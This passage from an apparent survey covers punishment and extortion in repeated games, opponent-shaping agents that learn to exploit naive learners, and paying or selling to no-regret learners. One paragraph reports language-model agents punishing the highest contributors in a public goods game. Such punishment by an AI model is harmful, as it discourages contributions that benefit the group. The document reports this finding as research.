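People can also respond to a fine by fining back or withdrawing. In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015), 120 people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs. For a fee of 1, weak players could impose a fine of 1 and strong players a fine of 4. The researchers also let either player sit out a round, so that a strong player couldn't force a weak one to accept exploitation.

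Fines didn't make defectors more cooperative. After a weak player defected on a cooperator, it cooperated in the next round 35 per cent of the time if the cooperator had fined it and 43 per cent if not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When both players were strong, the defector cooperated 22 per cent of the time after a fine and 71 per cent without one, so fines appeared to reduce cooperation.

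Players sometimes retaliated against strong punishers but never against weak ones. Weak players sat out 19 per cent of rounds with a strong partner, compared with 12 per cent with a weak one. But when they played, they cooperated 77 per cent of the time with a strong partner and 70 per cent with a weak one. The possibility of a large fine may have encouraged cooperation even though the fines themselves didn't.

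In *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment*, Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2016) repeated the study but let players choose how much to cooperate and used strong fines of 6. Fines from strong players again didn't increase cooperation. Both studies used pairs, in which a player can respond to a defector by defecting without hurting anyone else. In a larger group, defecting also harms cooperators, so targeted fines may be more useful.

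### Whether stronger fines help a group

Researchers disagree about how much the fine-to-fee ratio matters. Nikiforakis and Normann found in 2008 that cooperation and efficiency rose steadily as punishment became more effective. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) tested 360 versions of the game with 7,100 people, varying 14 features at once, including the ratio, which ranged from 1 to 4. Whether players could communicate was the most useful of these features for predicting how well groups with punishment would do, and the ratio was the least useful.

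The two findings can both be true, because the ratio may matter when all else is equal but have little effect compared with communication. Alsobay and colleagues add that their model may have fitted accidental patterns in the data on the ratio. All players in a game had the same ratio, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when one player has a better ratio than another.

It shows that higher contributions needn't leave a group better off. Punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of what players had, but reduced the groups' efficiency by 11 per cent. In a second round of experiments, the average reduction was 5.5 per cent, which could have been due to chance. The effect varied from a 44 per cent loss to a 43 per cent gain, depending on the rules of the game.

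In evolutionary models, where successful strategies spread through a population, the incentive that most increases cooperation can also differ from the one that most increases welfare. In *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions*, peer punishment increases cooperation the most, but peer reward does more for welfare. Punishers lose payoff only when they meet defectors, so they lose less as defectors become rarer.

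*Punishment in bipartite societies* (2026) compares a uniform population with one divided into two groups. The divided population cooperates more when fines are small relative to fees, and the uniform population cooperates more when fines are relatively large. Cooperation and welfare diverge most at intermediate ratios of fines to fees, so a moderate increase in punishing power could raise cooperation without raising welfare as much.

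In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), groups of four played a public goods game with and without punishment. The option to punish raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens, but it lowered those of language-model agents by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, depending on the model's size. Some models punished the highest contributors from the first round, before there was anything to retaliate against. A powerful agent that punished this way could discourage the contributions that benefit the group.

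Punishers may also do harm when they profit from punishing. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, found that people contributed less after being punished by someone who was paid to do it. They argue that payment makes it unclear whether the punisher is acting from principle or for money. Tang and colleagues compared APC with a method that gives learning agents extra reward for punishing. Under this method, both agents in a two-player coin-collecting game learned to punish every action and never learned to collect coins.

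## Unequal foresight

An agent that can neither pay nor fine its partner can still reward and punish it even-handedly by playing tit-for-tat. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that a player can also reward and punish unevenly, so that its partner does best by always cooperating but still gets the smaller share of the gain. This strategy, called extortion, requires no budget, but it works only if the partner adjusts its play to raise its own payoff.

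### A worked example

Adding 2 to every payoff in the prisoners' table makes the arithmetic easier and doesn't affect anyone's choices. Two cooperators then get 1 each and two defectors get 0 each. A player that defects on a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator gets −1. Cooperating still lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2.

Suppose player X follows a fixed rule in the repeated game: always defect after player Y defects, and cooperate with probability 5/7 after Y cooperates. Each time Y cooperates, Y loses 1 immediately and gets back 2 × 5/7 = 10/7 on average in the next round, a net gain of 3/7. X receives 2 from Y's cooperation and gives up 5/7 on average in return, a net gain of 9/7. X therefore gains three times as much as Y, however often Y cooperates.

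If Y always cooperates, X averages 9/7 per round (about 1.29) and Y averages 3/7 (about 0.43). Mutual cooperation would give each 1. Y can hurt X by defecting, but this also brings Y's payoff closer to 0.

Y must also give enough weight to the next round. With a discount factor of γ, the 10/7 is worth only 10γ/7 to Y, so Y does better by cooperating only if γ is above 0.7. A learner that considered only the current round would defect, and X would gain nothing.

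### Why the ratio holds against any opponent

X's rule is one of a family that enforces the relation

s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P).

Here s_X and s_Y are the players' average payoffs per round, P is the payoff for mutual defection, and χ is the extortion factor, which is 3 in the example. Press and Dyson derived the relation using determinants. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2013) gives a shorter proof based on how X's cooperation changes from round to round.

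X needs four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Count X's cooperation as 1 in a round where it cooperates and 0 in a round where it defects. X sets its probabilities so that, after a round in which the players get x and y, its cooperation changes on average by

φ[(x − P) − χ(y − P)],

where φ is a positive number that determines how strongly X reacts. With a factor of 3 and P = 0, the bracket is x − 3y.

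| X's move, Y's move | x − 3y | X's next chance of cooperating | With φ = 1/7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 1 − 3 = −2 | 1 − 2φ | 5/7 |
| Cooperate, defect | −1 − 6 = −7 | 1 − 7φ | 0 |
| Defect, cooperate | 2 + 3 = 5 | 5φ | 5/7 |
| Defect, defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over N rounds, these changes add up to the difference between X's cooperation at the end and at the start, which can't be more than 1. The average change per round is therefore at most 1/N, which shrinks to zero as the game goes on. This average also equals φ[(s_X − P) − χ(s_Y − P)], so the bracket must be zero, which gives the extortion relation.

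The proof makes no assumption about Y's strategy. Press and Dyson show that Y can't escape the relation by remembering more rounds than X or by changing its strategy quickly.

### How much an extortioner can take

X can choose any factor above 1, but the higher the factor, the less Y gains from cooperating. The table shows what X and Y each get if Y always cooperates.

| Extortion factor | X's chance of returning cooperation | X gets | Y gets | Total |
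|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tit-for-tat) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 5/7 | 1.29 | 0.43 | 1.71 |
| 10 | 4/7 | 1.43 | 0.14 | 1.57 |
| Very large | just over 1/2 | nearly 1.5 | just over 0 | about 1.5 |

X can't get more than 1.5, because Y would then have no reason to cooperate. This is still more than the roughly 1 that a prisoner gets on this scale if it alone can transfer reward. That prisoner has to give up 1 of its own reward to make up for the 1 that its partner loses by cooperating. An extortioner can instead cooperate in half the rounds, which gives Y an average of 1 per round and lowers its own reward by only 0.5. An agent can therefore give up less by influencing a partner through repeated play than by transferring reward.

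A player can also fix its partner's average payoff. If X cooperates with probability 3/4 after Y cooperates and 1/4 after Y defects, Y's payoff averages 0.5 whatever Y does. Press and Dyson show that X can hold Y's average payoff at any level between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. X could reward a learner for any pattern of behaviour X chose by slowly changing that level, much as LIO does with payments.

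### Extorting a learner

Press and Dyson tested a fixed extortioner against a learner that repeatedly made small changes to its strategy to raise its own payoff. They used another common set of payoffs, with 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and an extortion factor of 5. All ten versions of the learner that they show ended up fully cooperating, though they didn't prove that this always happens. The extortioner got 3.94 and the learner 1.59.

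In that experiment, a person worked out the extortioner's rule in advance. Learning agents later found similar rules for themselves.

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi et al., 2022) introduced M-FOS, a method that treats each episode as a single step in a longer game. After every episode, the partner updates its policy and M-FOS chooses its own for the next episode. M-FOS learns to maximize its total reward over 100 episodes, so it can accept a low reward now if this changes the partner's policy in a way that earns M-FOS more later. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it observes the partner's current policy but isn't given the partner's learning rule.

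With the original prison payoffs, M-FOS averaged −0.51 against a naive learner, which averaged −2.14. Two naive learners playing each other averaged −1.98 each. A fixed extortioner can't push its partner below −2, since the partner can always defect. M-FOS pushed the learner lower by playing tit-for-tat until the learner had become cooperative, then switching back and forth between an extortion-like policy and plain defection. The learner's policy changed only a little after each episode, so it kept responding to behaviour M-FOS had already abandoned. LIO's recipient lost out for a similar reason when it kept pulling the lever after the reward for doing so had fallen.

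To check this explanation, Lu and colleagues paired M-FOS with a partner that could see M-FOS's next policy and find the best response to it. M-FOS then got −0.71, and its policy closely resembled standard extortion. An extortioner with a factor of 3 would get almost the same against a full cooperator (9/7 − 2 ≈ −0.71).

The finding that the naive learner scores below −2 is less secure than the finding that M-FOS outscores it. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two optimization methods and reported the better result for each opponent. With the other method, M-FOS still scored higher, at about −0.75, but the naive learner got −1.69.

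### Shaper and larger games

Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, simplified this approach in a method called Shaper. It uses one neural network, which keeps its memory from one episode to the next while its partner learns. They trained Shaper against naive learners and then tested it against new ones.

One test was iterated matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. One wins 1 if the choices match, the other wins 1 if they differ, and the loser loses 1. A player that chooses at random breaks even on average against any opponent. Shaper averaged about 0.9 and the naive learner about −0.9, so Shaper won roughly 95 per cent of the rounds. Lu and colleagues describe a similar result for M-FOS in their version of the game. The learner moved towards whatever had recently been winning, and M-FOS anticipated these shifts.

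The Good Shepherd, a shaping method without this kind of memory, only broke even. This is consistent with Press and Dyson's proof that a longer memory gives no advantage against a fixed opponent with a short memory, because a naive learner keeps changing and Shaper can use its memory to follow those changes.

| Method and game | Shaping agent | Naive learner | Two naive learners together |
|---|---|---|---|
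| M-FOS, Prisoner's Dilemma | −0.51 | −2.14 | −1.98 each |
| Shaper, Prisoner's Dilemma | −0.1 | −2.8 | −2.0 each |
| Shaper, matching pennies | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 each |
| Shaper, Coin Game | 4.63 | −3.35 | 0.47 and 0.26 |
| Shaper, Prisoner's Dilemma on a map | 22.44 | 21.49 | 5.56 each |

These gaps depend heavily on the set-up. M-FOS won 0.20 per round from a naive learner in Lu and colleagues' version of matching pennies, but 0.8 in Khan and colleagues' version. So most of the difference between M-FOS's 0.20 and Shaper's 0.9 comes from the version of the game and the learner in it, not from a better shaping method.

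Shaper's result in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma is close to the most one-sided outcome possible, in which one player always defects and the other always cooperates. In the game in the last row, both agents got about four times as much reward as two naive learners. Agents in this game walk around a map collecting "cooperate" and "defect" coins, and the mix they hold determines how likely they are to cooperate when they meet. Early on, Shaper picked up almost all the coins, especially the "defect" ones. This left mostly "cooperate" coins for the naive learner, which got used to being rewarded for cooperating. M-FOS also raised both agents' rewards in this game, but its partner got more than it did (23.88 to 15.49).

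An agent that has already trained might also win only because it knows the game better. Khan and colleagues found that a trained agent could hold back a beginner in the Coin Game by reaching every coin first, so they also tested an ordinary learner that had finished training. It got 0.70 in the Coin Game and its partner got −0.3, a far smaller gap than Shaper's. On the map, it got slightly less than its partner. Experience alone therefore doesn't explain Shaper's results.

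### Learning-aware policy gradients

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, introduced a method that credits a shaping agent's action with rewards from later episodes as well as the current one, so it accounts for what the partner learns from that action. In their Prisoner's Dilemma tests, the partner learned from 16 parallel games, so any single action had little effect on it. The method adds up these small effects so that they aren't lost. It needs no access to the partner's policy or learning rule.

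Each agent played 20 episodes of ten rounds with a partner. It first encouraged naive learners to cooperate, then exploited them towards the end. In a simpler version, where the researchers could calculate average payoffs exactly, the learned policies closely matched Press and Dyson's extortion formula, while random policies did not.

M-FOS did worse in these tests than in Lu and colleagues' experiments. It defected from the start and earned less from the naive learners. Meulemans and colleagues explain that M-FOS gives too much weight to the current episode when the partner learns from many games at once. Lu and colleagues had avoided this problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma by calculating payoffs exactly.

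In a two-player version of Cleanup, naive learners paired with the new agents did an unfair share of the cleaning but still earned more than naive learners paired with less capable agents trained by the other methods. They earned more because there was less pollution and the agents spent less time freezing each other with their beams.

Lu and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma results suggest that the amount of foresight matters too. A naive learner scored −1.98 against another naive learner and −1.52 against LOLA, an earlier shaping method that anticipates only one learning step. Against M-FOS, which planned over 100 steps, it scored −2.14. The naive learner therefore did best against the partner with a little foresight and worst against the one with the most. The methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of foresight.

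### When both sides look ahead

Extortion policies can turn into cooperative ones when two learning-aware agents learn against each other. An extortioner rewards cooperation, so an agent learning against it does best by cooperating more. If both agents begin as extortioners, each learns to cooperate more, and their shares even out. Meulemans and colleagues observed this by training agents first against naive learners and then against each other.

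The agents need those naive partners to start cooperating. When Meulemans and colleagues trained a group of only learning-aware agents, it stayed in mutual defection. These agents don't see one another learn during a series of episodes, so they get no evidence that rewarding cooperation would change anyone's behaviour. Naive learners provide that evidence by becoming more cooperative when an agent rewards them.

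In the main Prisoner's Dilemma test, about three quarters of the partners were naive learners. The learning-aware agents had to work out from a partner's moves whether it was naive. They cooperated with one another and extorted the naive learners, even though the naive learners' presence made that cooperation possible.

Lu and colleagues had already used a similar training schedule without fully explaining why it worked. M-FOS started with naive partners and gradually switched to playing copies of itself. By the end, both copies mostly played tit-for-tat and got −1.01 each.

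Looking further ahead can also make cooperation harder. Meulemans and colleagues found that two LOLA agents cooperated if each anticipated only a few of the other's learning steps. When each anticipated 20 steps, they tried to extort each other and both did badly. One of these policies then faced a new naive learner and extorted it.

The losses can be much larger in Chicken. In Lu and colleagues' version, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 1, and the one who swerves gets −1. Both get 0 if both swerve and −100 if they crash. LOLA did well against naive learners by quickly committing to going straight, but two LOLA agents playing each other averaged −85.96, so they crashed about 86 per cent of the time.

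### Extortion in an evolving population

An extortioner does badly against another extortioner. If X keeps its gain at three times Y's while Y keeps its gain at three times X's, both gains must be zero. This limits how far extortion can spread when successful strategies multiply and meet more copies of themselves.

Suppose a population contains only extortioners with a factor of 3 and players that always cooperate. Hilbe and colleagues' formula gives a stable mix of two extortioners for every three cooperators. Each type then averages about 0.77, so even the extortioners get less than the 1 that everyone would get if all cooperated.

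Other strategies can also drive extortioners out. One is win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates after both players made the same move and defects otherwise. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2013) tested it against a strategy that fixes its opponent's payoff at 2, in a game where mutual cooperation pays 3. The coercive strategy won every direct contest, by about 2.45 to 2. But two players using the coercive strategy got only 2 each, while two using win-stay, lose-shift got 3 each. In simulated populations of 1,024 agents, win-stay, lose-shift took over.

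Coercive players could avoid this problem by recognizing and cooperating with one another. Adami and Hintze calculate that their example strategy would then beat players that always defect, provided it started with more than 20 per cent of the population. They expect the advantage to be short-lived because other players would evolve countermeasures, such as imitating the recognition signal.

Hilbe and colleagues found that extortion lasts only in very small populations, about ten players or fewer with the payoffs they used. In larger populations, extortioners can still help cooperation get started. They can spread by chance among players that always defect, and players using win-stay, lose-shift can then replace them.

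Extortion works better between two separate populations, because extortioners then never meet each other. Hilbe and colleagues suggest buyers and sellers, or rulers and subjects, as possible examples. They simulated hosts and the microbes living inside them, with the microbes adapting faster. The microbes did better at first, but the hosts later evolved extortion and took more than 90 per cent of the surplus. When both populations adapted at a similar speed, neither could extort the other.

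The slower side wins because an extortioner has to keep to its strategy. Once its partners always cooperate, it could earn more in the short run by always defecting, but its partners would then learn to defect too. In this model, the advantage comes from changing slowly, and neither side needs to predict anything.

### Opponents that refuse to yield

Press and Dyson accept that a player who understands the extortioner might refuse to cooperate, hoping for better terms. The game then resembles an ultimatum game, in which one side proposes a split and the other can reject it, which leaves both worse off.

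*Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (Chen and Fu, 2023) identifies "unbending" strategies, which make an extortioner earn less the more it demands. One such strategy always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and cooperates a quarter of the time after the other player defects. The table shows the results against this strategy, using the payoffs from the worked example.

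| Extortion factor | Extortioner gets | Unbending player gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.06 |

An extortioner that adjusts its factor to earn more will therefore lower it to 1, which is tit-for-tat. Until then, with a factor of 3, the unbending player gets 0.23 by refusing instead of the 0.43 it would get by always cooperating. If the extortioner becomes fair, the unbending player then gets 1. Refusing earns it more overall if the extortioner becomes fair before about three quarters of the game has passed.

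If the extortioner never adjusts, refusing only makes both players worse off. Press and Dyson describe such an extortioner as having "gone to lunch". The outcome can therefore depend on which player commits first, and the one with more foresight doesn't always win. In Chicken, LOLA went straight after its first update, and M-FOS had to give way despite planning much further ahead, getting −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87. When Lu and colleagues also let M-FOS choose its starting policy, it got 0.5 and LOLA got −1.5.

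Extortion is also not the best strategy against every opponent. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) compared 195 strategies in thousands of computer tournaments in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* and found none that did well in every kind of tournament. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* describes a reciprocal strategy that bases each move on the previous two rounds. It beat a wide range of other strategies in direct contests and also increased cooperation when it entered a mixed population.

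### Exploitation between identical learners

One learner can also end up exploiting another without any advantage in foresight. Suppose two naive learners play Lu and colleagues' version of Chicken, and driver 2 goes straight with probability y. Driver 1 expects (1 − y) − 100y from going straight and −y from swerving, a difference of 1 − 100y. Driver 1 therefore does better by going straight only if driver 2 goes straight less than 1 per cent of the time. The same holds for driver 2.

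Suppose each driver changes its probability of going straight in proportion to this difference, and both learn at the same speed. Driver 1 starts at 50 per cent and driver 2 at 40 per cent. Both begin to swerve more, but driver 2 changes faster because its opponent is more likely to go straight. Once driver 2 almost always swerves, it becomes safe for driver 1 to go straight, and driver 1 learns to do so every time. Driver 1 ends with a payoff of 1 and driver 2 with −1. If their starting probabilities had been swapped, driver 2 would have won.

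A single lopsided run can't show that one agent had better foresight, because a lucky starting point could produce the same result. Lu and colleagues started their agents from many random policies and averaged the results, so luck is unlikely to explain M-FOS's advantage over naive learners. The same averaging could hide exploitation between identical learners, because each one's wins would cancel out the other's.

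## How large a budget must be to steer agents that learn

LIO influences a partner by calculating how that partner learns, and M-FOS does so through long practice against one. Research on steering, which uses payments to move learning agents to a chosen outcome, requires much less information. It assumes only that each agent does about as well, over time, as its best single action would have done. This is enough to calculate how much money a giver needs.

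### What a no-regret learner guarantees

A learner's regret is the difference between what its best single action would have earned, if played in every round against the same moves by the others, and what the learner did earn. After T rounds it is

R(T) = max over a of Σ uₜ(a) − Σ uₜ(aₜ).

Here uₜ(a) is the reward that action a would have brought in round t, including any payment, and aₜ is the action the learner took. If a learner earned 60 over 100 rounds and playing its best single action every round would have earned 70, its regret is 10, or 0.1 per round.

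A no-regret learner's regret per round shrinks to zero as the game goes on, whatever the other agents do. With many standard methods, total regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. It might be 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, so regret per round would fall from 0.01 to 0.001.

This guarantee takes the other agents' moves as given. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gains 1 whatever the other prisoner does, so every act of cooperation adds 1 to a learner's regret. A no-regret learner that chooses one move at a time therefore stops cooperating unless someone pays it, even if its partner plays tit-for-tat. Extortion fails against it for the same reason. In the long run, the guarantee also rules out the loss that M-FOS inflicted on its naive partner, which would have done better by always defecting.

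### Why a fixed total is not enough

In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2026, first presented in 2024), Zhang, Farina and colleagues study a mediator that pays agents but doesn't play the game itself. The agents' payoffs lie between 0 and 1. In each round, the mediator sets what it will pay each agent for each outcome, and it can't impose fines. It knows the game and a limit on the agents' regret. It succeeds if both its average payment per round and the "directness gap", the average gap between what the agents do and the target, shrink to zero as the number of rounds grows.

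No fixed total budget is always enough to steer agents that learn. In the example that proves this, two agents can settle on either A or B, and the mediator wants B. The agents play A whenever A is still an equilibrium with the payments included. When the payments are too large for that, they choose an outcome that costs the mediator more than ½. A mediator with a budget of 10 can afford fewer than 20 such rounds. The regret from those rounds stays below a fixed limit, while the regret allowed for a no-regret learner grows with √T, where T is the number of rounds. The agents can therefore play A in all but about 120 rounds, however long the game lasts, and still count as no-regret learners.

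This is a worst case. The proof uses agents designed to return to A, but many learners would stay at B once there, because B is also an equilibrium. A fixed sum may still work on a particular learner, but a mediator that knows only that its agents have no regret can't rely on one.

### Payments that shrink to nothing on average

A budget that grows more slowly than the number of rounds is enough. Suppose the target is a pure equilibrium, in which each agent always takes one particular action. Let dⱼ be 1 if agent j takes its target action and 0 if it doesn't. Zhang, Farina and colleagues pay agent i

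pᵢ = dᵢ × (1 + α − the product of dⱼ over all the other agents),

where α is a small bonus.

| What happens | Payment to agent i |
|---|---|
| Everyone takes the target action | α |
| Agent i does, but someone else doesn't | 1 + α |
| Agent i doesn't | 0 |

If the others take their target actions, agent i can't gain by departing because the target is an equilibrium, and the bonus makes departing worse by at least α. If someone else departs, agent i might lose up to 1 by sticking to the target, but the larger payment covers that loss. Taking the target action is therefore better by at least α in every case.

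Each departure then adds at least α to an agent's regret, so an agent whose regret is at most R can depart in at most R/α rounds. A smaller bonus costs less when everyone follows the plan, but it allows more departures, and for each one the mediator must pay 1 + α to the agents that stayed. To balance the two costs, Zhang, Farina and colleagues set α = √ε, where ε = 4nR(T)/T and n is the number of agents. They prove that the average payment to each agent and the directness gap are then both at most 2√ε when T is large enough that α ≤ 1.

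With two agents and R(T) = √T, the limits are as follows.

| Rounds | Average payment per agent, at most | Total per agent, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.57 | 5,700 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.18 | 179,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.057 | 5,700,000 |

When the game becomes 100 times as long, the upper bound on the average payment falls to about a third of its earlier value, and the upper bound on the total grows about 32-fold. Zhang, Farina and colleagues did not try to tighten the constants in these bounds, so the growth rate is more informative than the amounts.

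The mediator also needs a high enough cap on what it can pay each agent in a single round. The cap must be slightly more than 1, the full range of an agent's payoffs, even though the mediator seldom has to pay that much. If the cap is much lower, the larger payment might not cover what an agent loses when others depart, however large the mediator's total budget is.

### When the payments can never stop

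This method works because the target is already an equilibrium. Suppose instead that an agent would gain g per round by deviating from the target, and that the mediator pays the agent an average of p per round. If the agents play the target in nearly every round, this agent's regret is at least about g − p per round. A no-regret learner's average regret must shrink to zero, so p can't stay below g.

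A giver that wants a no-regret prisoner to cooperate must therefore give it at least 1 in nearly every round. The total is about 1,000 over 1,000 rounds and grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The prisoner goes back to defecting when the budget runs out.

A mediator may have to keep paying even when it can also give the players information. Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues (2025), in *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players*, studied two players who decide whether to invest without knowing if conditions are good or bad. The mediator knows, can send both players a signal, and wants both to invest every time. For some payoffs, signals don't achieve this even when combined with shrinking payments, so the mediator has to keep paying a constant amount on average. They also found that a round of signalling before the game starts makes the players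 learn faster, but only by a constant factor.

Lasting payments can still be worthwhile. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, calculate the largest benefit per round, net of payments, that a principal (the paying party) can get. The maximum is taken over all arrangements that no agent would gain by leaving. If the principal values one prisoner's cooperation at 2 and has to pay 1 for it, the maximum is 1. Against some no-regret agents, no principal can earn more than this maximum in the long run, even if it knows the game exactly.

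A giver can fund a lasting payment out of what it gains in the same round, so it needs little in reserve as long as the arrangement is profitable. But a one-off switch between equilibria may require the giver to spend a large sum before it gains anything.

### Paying for a switch: an illustration

In a hypothetical example, two agents exchange data and have to use the same format. If both use format X, agent 1 gets 1 and agent 2 gets 3. If both use format Y, agent 1 gets 3 and agent 2 gets 1. If their formats differ, both get 0. Sharing either format is an equilibrium, and the agents currently use X.

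Agent 1 wants to change from X to Y. While agent 1 still uses X, agent 2 loses 3 whenever it tries Y, so agent 1 transfers 4 to it each time it does. Suppose agent 2 needs 12 rounds of these transfers to learn to choose Y. Agent 1 then also changes to Y and stops the transfers. Agent 2 stays with Y because going back to X alone would give it 0 instead of 1.

| | Agent 1, per round | Agent 2, per round |
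|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | 1 | 3 |
| During the switch (12 rounds) | −4 | 4 |
| After the switch | 3 | 1 |

Agent 1 is 5 worse off in each of the 12 rounds of the switch, or 60 in total. It then gains 2 per round, so it makes up the loss after 30 more rounds. The switch is therefore worthwhile for agent 1 only if more than 42 rounds remain when it begins. Over 100 rounds, agent 1 gets 216 instead of 100, while agent 2 gets 136 instead of 300. Their combined reward falls from 400 to 352 because they produce nothing during the switch.

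If agent 1 has only 40 to spend, it can pay for ten of the 12 rounds. Agent 2 then returns to X and agent 1 has lost 50 for nothing, so it does better not to start. It could try later if it can save 8 more from its income. But if its cap is 3, saving won't help, because agent 1 can never outweigh what agent 2 loses by trying Y.

Agent 2 can buy a switch back to X on the same terms if it has the money. Two rich agents might keep paying for switches that never raise their combined reward above 4 per round. If only one agent can pay, the pair ends up with the format that agent prefers.

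### When the giver sees or knows less

A mediator that observes less needs a higher cap. In games with several moves, it may see only the moves the agents make, not what they would have done in other situations. Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove that, in this case, no constant cap is enough for every game.

The example is a version of Stag Hunt with n players. Usually just one player moves, and gets ½ for foraging and nothing for hunting. Once in every n + 1 games, on average, all the players move in turn, and the game ends as soon as one forages. If all of them hunt, each gets 1. When everyone is foraging, the mediator has to make hunting attractive to someone. If it pays players for hunting when they move alone, it must keep paying after they have all learned to hunt. The only other option is to pay when a player hunts and the next one forages. This happens about 1/n as often, so the payment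 has to be more than n/2.

Steering becomes possible again if the cap can grow with the length of the game, but the average payment then falls much more slowly than when the mediator sees everything. The game has to last 256 times as long to halve the average payment, instead of 16 times as long.

A mediator may also not know what the agents want. Zhang, Chen and colleagues show how a principal can find this out by paying. With a single agent, the method has three steps:

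1. The principal starts by paying the same amount for every action.
2. After each round, it lowers the payment for the action the agent chose and raises the others.
3. It continues until the payments cancel out the agent's preferences, then takes their average.

Suppose action A is worth 0.7 to the agent and action B is worth 0.3. The principal's payments average about 0.8 for A and 1.2 for B, and the difference of 0.4 equals how much more the agent values A. The principal pays about 1 per round while it learns, and halving its error takes about four times as many rounds. A principal that can afford this can remove the bargaining power an agent gets from keeping its preferences private.

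Steering a learner is much easier with payments than through one's own moves alone. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025), the stronger party can influence the learner only through its moves. According to Zhang, Chen and colleagues, that party may be unable to discover the learner's payoffs unless it knows the details of how the learner learns.

Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, study a mediator that starts without knowing the agents' payoffs and sees only how each game turned out. It still steers the agents to the equilibrium it prefers, with average payments that shrink to zero. However, Yorulmaz and Başar assume that each agent keeps a separate record of its experience for each signal the mediator sends, so the mediator can make the agents learn afresh by sending a new signal. Learners that pool all their experience would not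 respond this way.

### Choosing what to pay for

A giver with a limited budget also has to decide which actions to reward. *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in a Markov decision process, where a single agent's actions change the situation it faces next. The giver, called the principal, can add a bonus to any action in any situation, as long as the bonuses it offers total no more than a budget B. The agent, which plans perfectly and doesn't need to learn, then chooses the policy that earns it the most total reward, including bonuses, and settles ties in the principal's favour.

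In one example, the agent's favourite route gives it 8 and the principal 2. A second route gives the agent 7 and the principal 3.5, and a third gives them 6 and 5.

| Budget | Route taken | Agent gets, with bonus | Principal gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First | 8 | 2 |
| 1 | Second | 8 | 3.5 |
| 1.5 | Second | 8 | 3.5 |
| 2 | Third | 8 | 5 |

Ben-Porat and colleagues worked out the result for a budget of 1, and the other rows follow from the same figures. The principal's reward rises in steps, so raising the budget from 1 to 1.5 gains it nothing. The agent gets 8 in every row because the principal offers no more than it must. The principal's total leaves out what it spends, so the budget works like the fixed allowance in Lupu and Precup's experiment.

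Finding the best bonuses is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. The difficulty is the same as in the knapsack problem. Suppose a principal with a budget of 10 can buy one action worth 9 at a cost of 6, and two others worth 7 that cost 5 each. The first action gives the most value for money, but buying it leaves too little for either of the others. The principal does better to buy the other two, which are worth 14 together.

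Ben-Porat and colleagues found fast approximate methods for two kinds of problem. The first, STAR, applies when each situation can be reached from only one other. It does at least as well as the best plan for budget B, but may spend up to B(1 + α), where α can be as small as the principal likes. Halving α makes the calculation take about eight times as long. The second, DFAR, applies when every action has only one possible result and the process ends after H steps. It may exceed the budget by up to Hε and comes within Hε of the best result, where ε is the size of the units in which it counts reward. With STAR, a principal whose budget is 1 per cent larger than a rival's can match the rival's best plan without finding the exact solution.

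### Selling to a learner

A strategic party can also profit from a learner's memory. In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) consider a seller that offers one item per round to the same buyer. The item is worth ¼ to the buyer in half of the rounds, ½ in a quarter of them and 1 in the rest, so its average value is ½. The best fixed price earns the seller ¼ per round, or 300 over 1,200 rounds.

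Suppose the buyer, for each of the three values, chooses whichever option has earned it the most in total so far. Braverman and colleagues call this kind of learner mean-based, a class that includes many standard methods, such as multiplicative weights and EXP3. The seller gives the item away for the first 600 rounds and then charges 1.

| Value to the buyer | Rounds 1 to 600 (free) | Rounds 601 to 1,200 (price 1) | Buyer's total gain |
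|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | Takes it | Buys until round 800 | 0 |
| ½ | Takes it | Buys to the end | 0 |
| 1 | Takes it | Buys to the end | 150 |

When the item is worth ½, the buyer gains ½ per round while it is free and loses ½ per round afterwards. Buying still has a higher total payoff than not buying until the last round, so the buyer keeps overpaying. The seller earns 200 in rounds 601 to 800, when the buyer always buys, and 200 in the last 400 rounds, when the buyer buys half the time, for a total of 400 instead of 300.

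With more options and careful timing, the seller can take almost the entire value of 600. The buyer still has no regret in the technical sense, because it is no worse off than if it had bought nothing.

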